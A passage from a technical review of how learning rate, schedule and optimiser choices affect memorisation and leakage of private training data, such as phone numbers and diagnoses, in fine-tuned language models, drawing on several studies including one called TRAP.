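For a distance of 0.5 and a curvature of 2, the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.25, and halving the curvature halves the rise. In the experiments, the formula usually overestimated the rise, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

Curvature along the fine-tuning direction grew as pretraining continued, and higher peak rates made it smaller. This agrees with the edge of stability. In full-batch training with Adam, the limit on rescaled sharpness rises tenfold when the rate falls to a tenth of its peak, so a long decay would give the weights more time to move into sharper regions. Watts and colleagues did not report curvature for different decay lengths, but they found indirect evidence for this effect. Models with shorter decays degraded less when random noise or rounding disturbed their weights.

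They also used sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises directly for flat regions of the loss. Fine-tuning on code to the same loss then raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 after ordinary training. Using the method only during the final decay, the last 10% of training, kept much of the benefit. This supports the idea that the decay phase largely determines how fragile the model is.

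The result partly carried over to an existing language model with about a billion weights, which the researchers trained on another 50 billion tokens. With sharpness-aware minimisation, the model's average benchmark score was slightly worse before any further changes, at 42.9 against 43.2 without it. Its score fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 40% less after 4-bit rounding, but the method did not help after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

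These experiments measure how much general ability a model loses. They don't measure how often it repeats its training text.

### Learning rates and leaked text

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied language models of up to 13 billion weights. Larger models memorised more of the training data before validation loss began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting. In a sweep of learning rates, the number of passes through a dataset needed to memorise 90% of it first fell as the rate increased, then rose again. Larger models were less sensitive to the rate.

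The study defined memorisation broadly, counting a token as memorised whenever the model's top guess for it was correct. If a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", the token counts as memorised whether the model copied a sentence or learned a fact. The study was an early step in tracing memorisation during training, but it reveals little about the memorisation of secrets such as addresses.

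Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied such secrets directly. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned one model on each half, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same text. If one model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.005, the natural logarithms differ by 4.6. General patterns raise both probabilities, so they cancel out in the difference. The method is similar to Feldman's memorisation score but needs only two models.

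They used student essays containing names and contact details, artificial job applications, and medical cases in which each diagnosis belonged to a made-up patient number. To test for memorisation in the medical set, they asked for the diagnosis from the patient number alone. A leakage score measures how well an attacker could separate secrets in the training set from similar ones outside it, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

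The researchers varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 and stopped each run at its lowest validation loss. Leakage rose with the rate in 14 of 15 series of runs. The size of the effect depended on how they calculated the score:

| Dataset | Score based on the model's own probabilities, lowest to highest rate | Score based on comparison with the other model, lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|---|
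| Essays | near 0 to about 0.5 | about 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Medical cases | about 0.3 to 0.8 | flat, near 0.65 |

On the essays, the smallest model leaked least at the lowest learning rate, even though it trained for nine or ten epochs at that rate and three to five at the higher ones. Longer training therefore did not cause the difference.

Runs at the lowest rate also leaked less than other runs with the same training loss. On the medical cases, after every run's training loss had fallen to about zero, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was still 0.3 to 0.4 on the first score. On the second score, the gap was about 0.1 for the larger of the two models tested and about 0.05 for the smaller. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they cannot explain the result.

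Another experiment suggests that memorisation depends on how strongly each example influences an update. The researchers updated the model on one medical case at a time instead of in batches of 16, which gave each case about 16 times the influence on its update. The model then memorised as much in one pass as it did in 70 epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate. On the essays, which are long documents containing a few secrets, it memorised less from one pass of single-example updates than from ordinary training.

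Early stopping removed much of the leakage but protected rare secrets poorly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 job applications, each containing a random "favourite number", into a set of 2,000 ordinary ones. A model trained only on those 20 reached its lowest validation loss after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept improving the validation loss for about ten epochs. The model saw the secret numbers again in each epoch, and memorised them far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 alone.

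### Why the classifier pattern reverses

Tanaka and colleagues' classifier fitted wrong labels at a constant learning rate of 0.02 but resisted them at 0.2. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the lower rate was safer. No experiment has isolated the cause of this reversal, but differences between the two settings may contribute to it.

Correctly labelled examples counteract a wrong label when they share features with the mislabelled example. But no other record contradicts a student's phone number or a patient's diagnosis, so the model can store such a detail without undoing anything useful it has learned. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues guess, but have not tested, that a larger step may store more of the detail before later updates degrade it.

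Fine-tuning also begins with a pretrained model, which has already learned most of the shared patterns that a new classifier learns during its high-rate phase. On the medical sets with 200 or more cases, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch at every rate up to 0.0001, so a high-rate phase had little time to help. Held-out loss got worse as the rate rose, whereas in classifiers a high starting rate usually improves test accuracy.

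A higher rate can also speed up copying in models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained small diffusion and GPT models this way on the even-or-odd rule, with groups of six cells and constant rates from 0.00001 to 0.003. The diffusion model learned the rule and began copying earliest at a rate of 0.0001, and did both later at higher or lower rates. Raising the rate from the lowest values also made the GPT do both sooner, but at 0.001 and above it did neither.

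Tirumala and colleagues had found the same fall and rise. Up to a point, a higher learning rate speeds up everything, including memorisation. Above that point, training becomes too unstable to fit details. Tanaka and colleagues' rate of 0.2 may be above that point for wrong labels, while most fine-tuning rates may be below it. But no rate in Wang and colleagues' sweep clearly separated learning the rule from copying. In the GPT, stronger weight decay separated them better, because it delayed copying more than it delayed learning the rule.

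The sweep locates the turning point only roughly. Groups of six cells are at the edge of what these models can learn, and when the researchers repeated the run at a learning rate of 0.0001, one of three diffusion models did not learn the rule before it started to copy. The fine-tuning results also do not fully fit the pattern, because leakage was still high at 0.0005, a rate that badly damaged the models.

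The optimiser may matter as well. With SGD, which Tanaka and colleagues used, a faint gradient makes a small change. With Adam, the usual choice for language models, it can make a large one. Suppose a weight has received almost no gradient for a long time and one example then produces a gradient g. With the usual settings, the running average of gradients becomes 0.1g and the running average of squared gradients 0.001g². The step is then

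η · 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2η

for a positive g of any size. A detail that occurs in a single record can therefore move a weight by several times the learning rate, however faint its gradient. Wang and colleagues' sweeps all used Adam or a close variant, and neither they nor Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran the same rates with SGD for comparison.

The schedules also differ. Classifiers memorised most after a cut in the rate, but Wang and colleagues kept the rate constant throughout, and the essay runs kept it constant after a short warm-up. A language model that began fine-tuning at a high rate might still leak more after a cut.

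Finally, the two fields measure different things. Researchers who study wrong labels count the network's top answers, whereas a leakage score rises as soon as the model gives a training secret slightly more probability than a similar unseen one, even if its top answer is something else. A classifier that resists wrong labels at a high rate could still give them slightly more probability because it trained on them. Part of the rate's effect on the first leakage score comes from confidence, because larger steps raise the probability the model gives to everything it trained on. Comparing the model with a second one trained at the same rate removes that part, and on the medical cases the rate's effect on leakage at the stopping point then nearly disappeared.
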